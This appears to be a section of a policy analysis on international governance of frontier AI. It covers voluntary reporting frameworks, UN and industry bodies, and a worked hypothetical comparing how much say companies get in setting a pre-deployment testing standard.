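It isn't clear who reads the reports. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first 24, which ran from 9 to 60 pages, and surveyed 110 people who work on AI. About half the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The reports were mostly high-level and hard to verify, and often did not distinguish what an organisation already did from what it planned. Large developers, which could have given the most detail, tended to refer readers to documents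 they had published elsewhere. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could count a good report in a company's favour when buying AI, which would give officials a reason to read it.

Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework had submitted a report. This is only weak evidence against the idea that companies comply better with rules they helped write, because reporting was voluntary and some of the 17 may have had no advanced AI to report on.

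According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, the new version makes reports easier to compare by combining tick-box answers with free text. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* could therefore count practices across the 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. Of the 26 organisations that build or use AI agents, 20 reported specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. It would have been useful for a regulator to know this before the July break-in at Hugging Face, though the reports don't show whether any of the eight assess those risks well.

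### UN bodies, the industry's own forum and proposed partnerships

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a forty-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence without recommending policy. Its members serve as individuals, so a company's researcher can sit on the panel but cannot represent the company there. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Companies can speak at the Dialogue alongside governments, but the outcome is a summary by its chairs, so there is no text to negotiate.

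The panel has already examined a company's failure, the July break-in. It published an account of the incident as the General Assembly opened in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation. This gave governments an account by scientists who did not speak for the company, though the scientists still depended on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed.

The Frontier Model Forum belongs entirely to the companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. An international body could avoid organising an election by letting the Forum choose the companies' delegates. This would leave out Mistral and DeepSeek and give the United States most of the industry's representation, because all six of those members are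 American.

Some researchers have proposed bodies in which governments and companies would build AI together. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership that would develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it. It would resemble Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and would need Gavi's rules on recusal because participating companies could have a financial interest in its decisions.

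In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) separates making rules from building models. States would regulate their own developers, and an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor the states. A country without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. The United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models in a joint project.

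The agency could withhold access to chips, which would give it leverage that most proposed AI bodies lack. Belfield concedes that the plan would be less attractive if developers found ways to make frontier models with much less computing power. The joint project also creates a new conflict of interest, because a government that part-owns a frontier model has a reason to want lenient rules for it. The plan depends on American leadership, which looked more likely in 2024 than after the White House rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council.

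### One testing rule under three designs

Suppose thirty states create a body to set standards for frontier AI. Each has one vote, and adopting a standard requires two-thirds of all votes. Members promise to turn each standard into national law and to ban models that violate it from their markets.

Developers elect ten company delegates for three-year terms, with no more than two from any home state. Delegates register their interests. When the body discusses their own company's models, they leave the room and do not get the papers. The secretariat publishes every draft. A levy on the ten companies pays for twenty participants from poorer states and civil society. Sending an engineer to mobile-standards meetings costs an estimated $300,000 a year. At that rate, the twenty participants would cost $6 million a year, or $600,000 per company.

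The secretariat drafts this rule: *An independent laboratory must test every new frontier model for hacking ability for 30 days before the developer puts it to any use, including use by its own staff.*

Developers have noticed a flaw in the draft that the officials have missed. They make dozens of slightly different versions of a model, and if each counts as new, the laboratories will never keep up. Developers also object, mostly out of self-interest, to the clause on staff use, because it would delay their own research.

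**Companies vote.** Company delegates point out the flaw at the first meeting, and the drafters limit the rule to versions with substantially greater abilities. The companies then oppose the clause on staff use. A standard needs 27 of the forty votes, so the ten companies can block it if four states join them. They find four that host developers or hope to. The drafters drop the clause, and the rule passes easily. All ten companies readily comply, but the most capable models, which they never release, are not tested.

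**Companies speak but do not vote.** They raise the same two points in published comments. An engineer from one company proposes wording for the definition of a new model, a rival corrects it, and the drafters accept the result. The companies lose on staff use, because opponents now need eleven states to block the rule and it passes by 24 votes to 6. But one of the six opposing states is home to several large developers, and it declines to make the rule law. The other states can keep those developers' untested products off their markets, but they can't apply the rule to models that the developers use only in their home state.

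**Companies only answer questions.** The companies truthfully answer the secretariat's questions about how long a test takes, what it costs and how many laboratories could do it. Nobody asks how many versions of a model a developer makes in a month, so the flawed definition stays in the rule, which passes by 24 to 6. Within weeks the laboratories have a long queue that includes minor security updates. Regulators start granting exemptions privately, case by case, and the body takes a year to correct the definition.

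| | Companies vote | Companies speak | Companies answer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a new model | Workable from the start | Workable from the start | Unworkable for a year |
| Use by the developer's own staff | Not covered | Covered, where states pass the law | Covered, where states pass the law |
| States needed to block the rule | 4, with all ten companies | 11 | 11 |
| Main gain | Willing compliance | Companies' knowledge without their veto | Least room for companies to bargain |
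| Main loss | The most capable models go untested | A home state may stay out | Officials miss what they don't ask about |

The design in which companies only answer questions would work much better if the secretariat sent them the full draft and asked which words would cause problems. The main difference from the design in which companies speak would then be who starts the conversation. Companies could also exaggerate in their answers, and their rivals would have no chance to object unless the exchange was published.

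The choice between the other two depends on how much of the danger comes from models that developers use internally. Suppose it is half, and that testing works equally well on every model it covers. A rule limited to released models then deals with at most half the danger, or 45% if nine-tenths of the released models, weighted by risk, are tested. The wider rule does better if the developers who obey it are responsible for more than 45% of the total danger. If the state that stayed out were the United States, that share might be lower, and the weaker rule that the companies had voted for would then protect people better.
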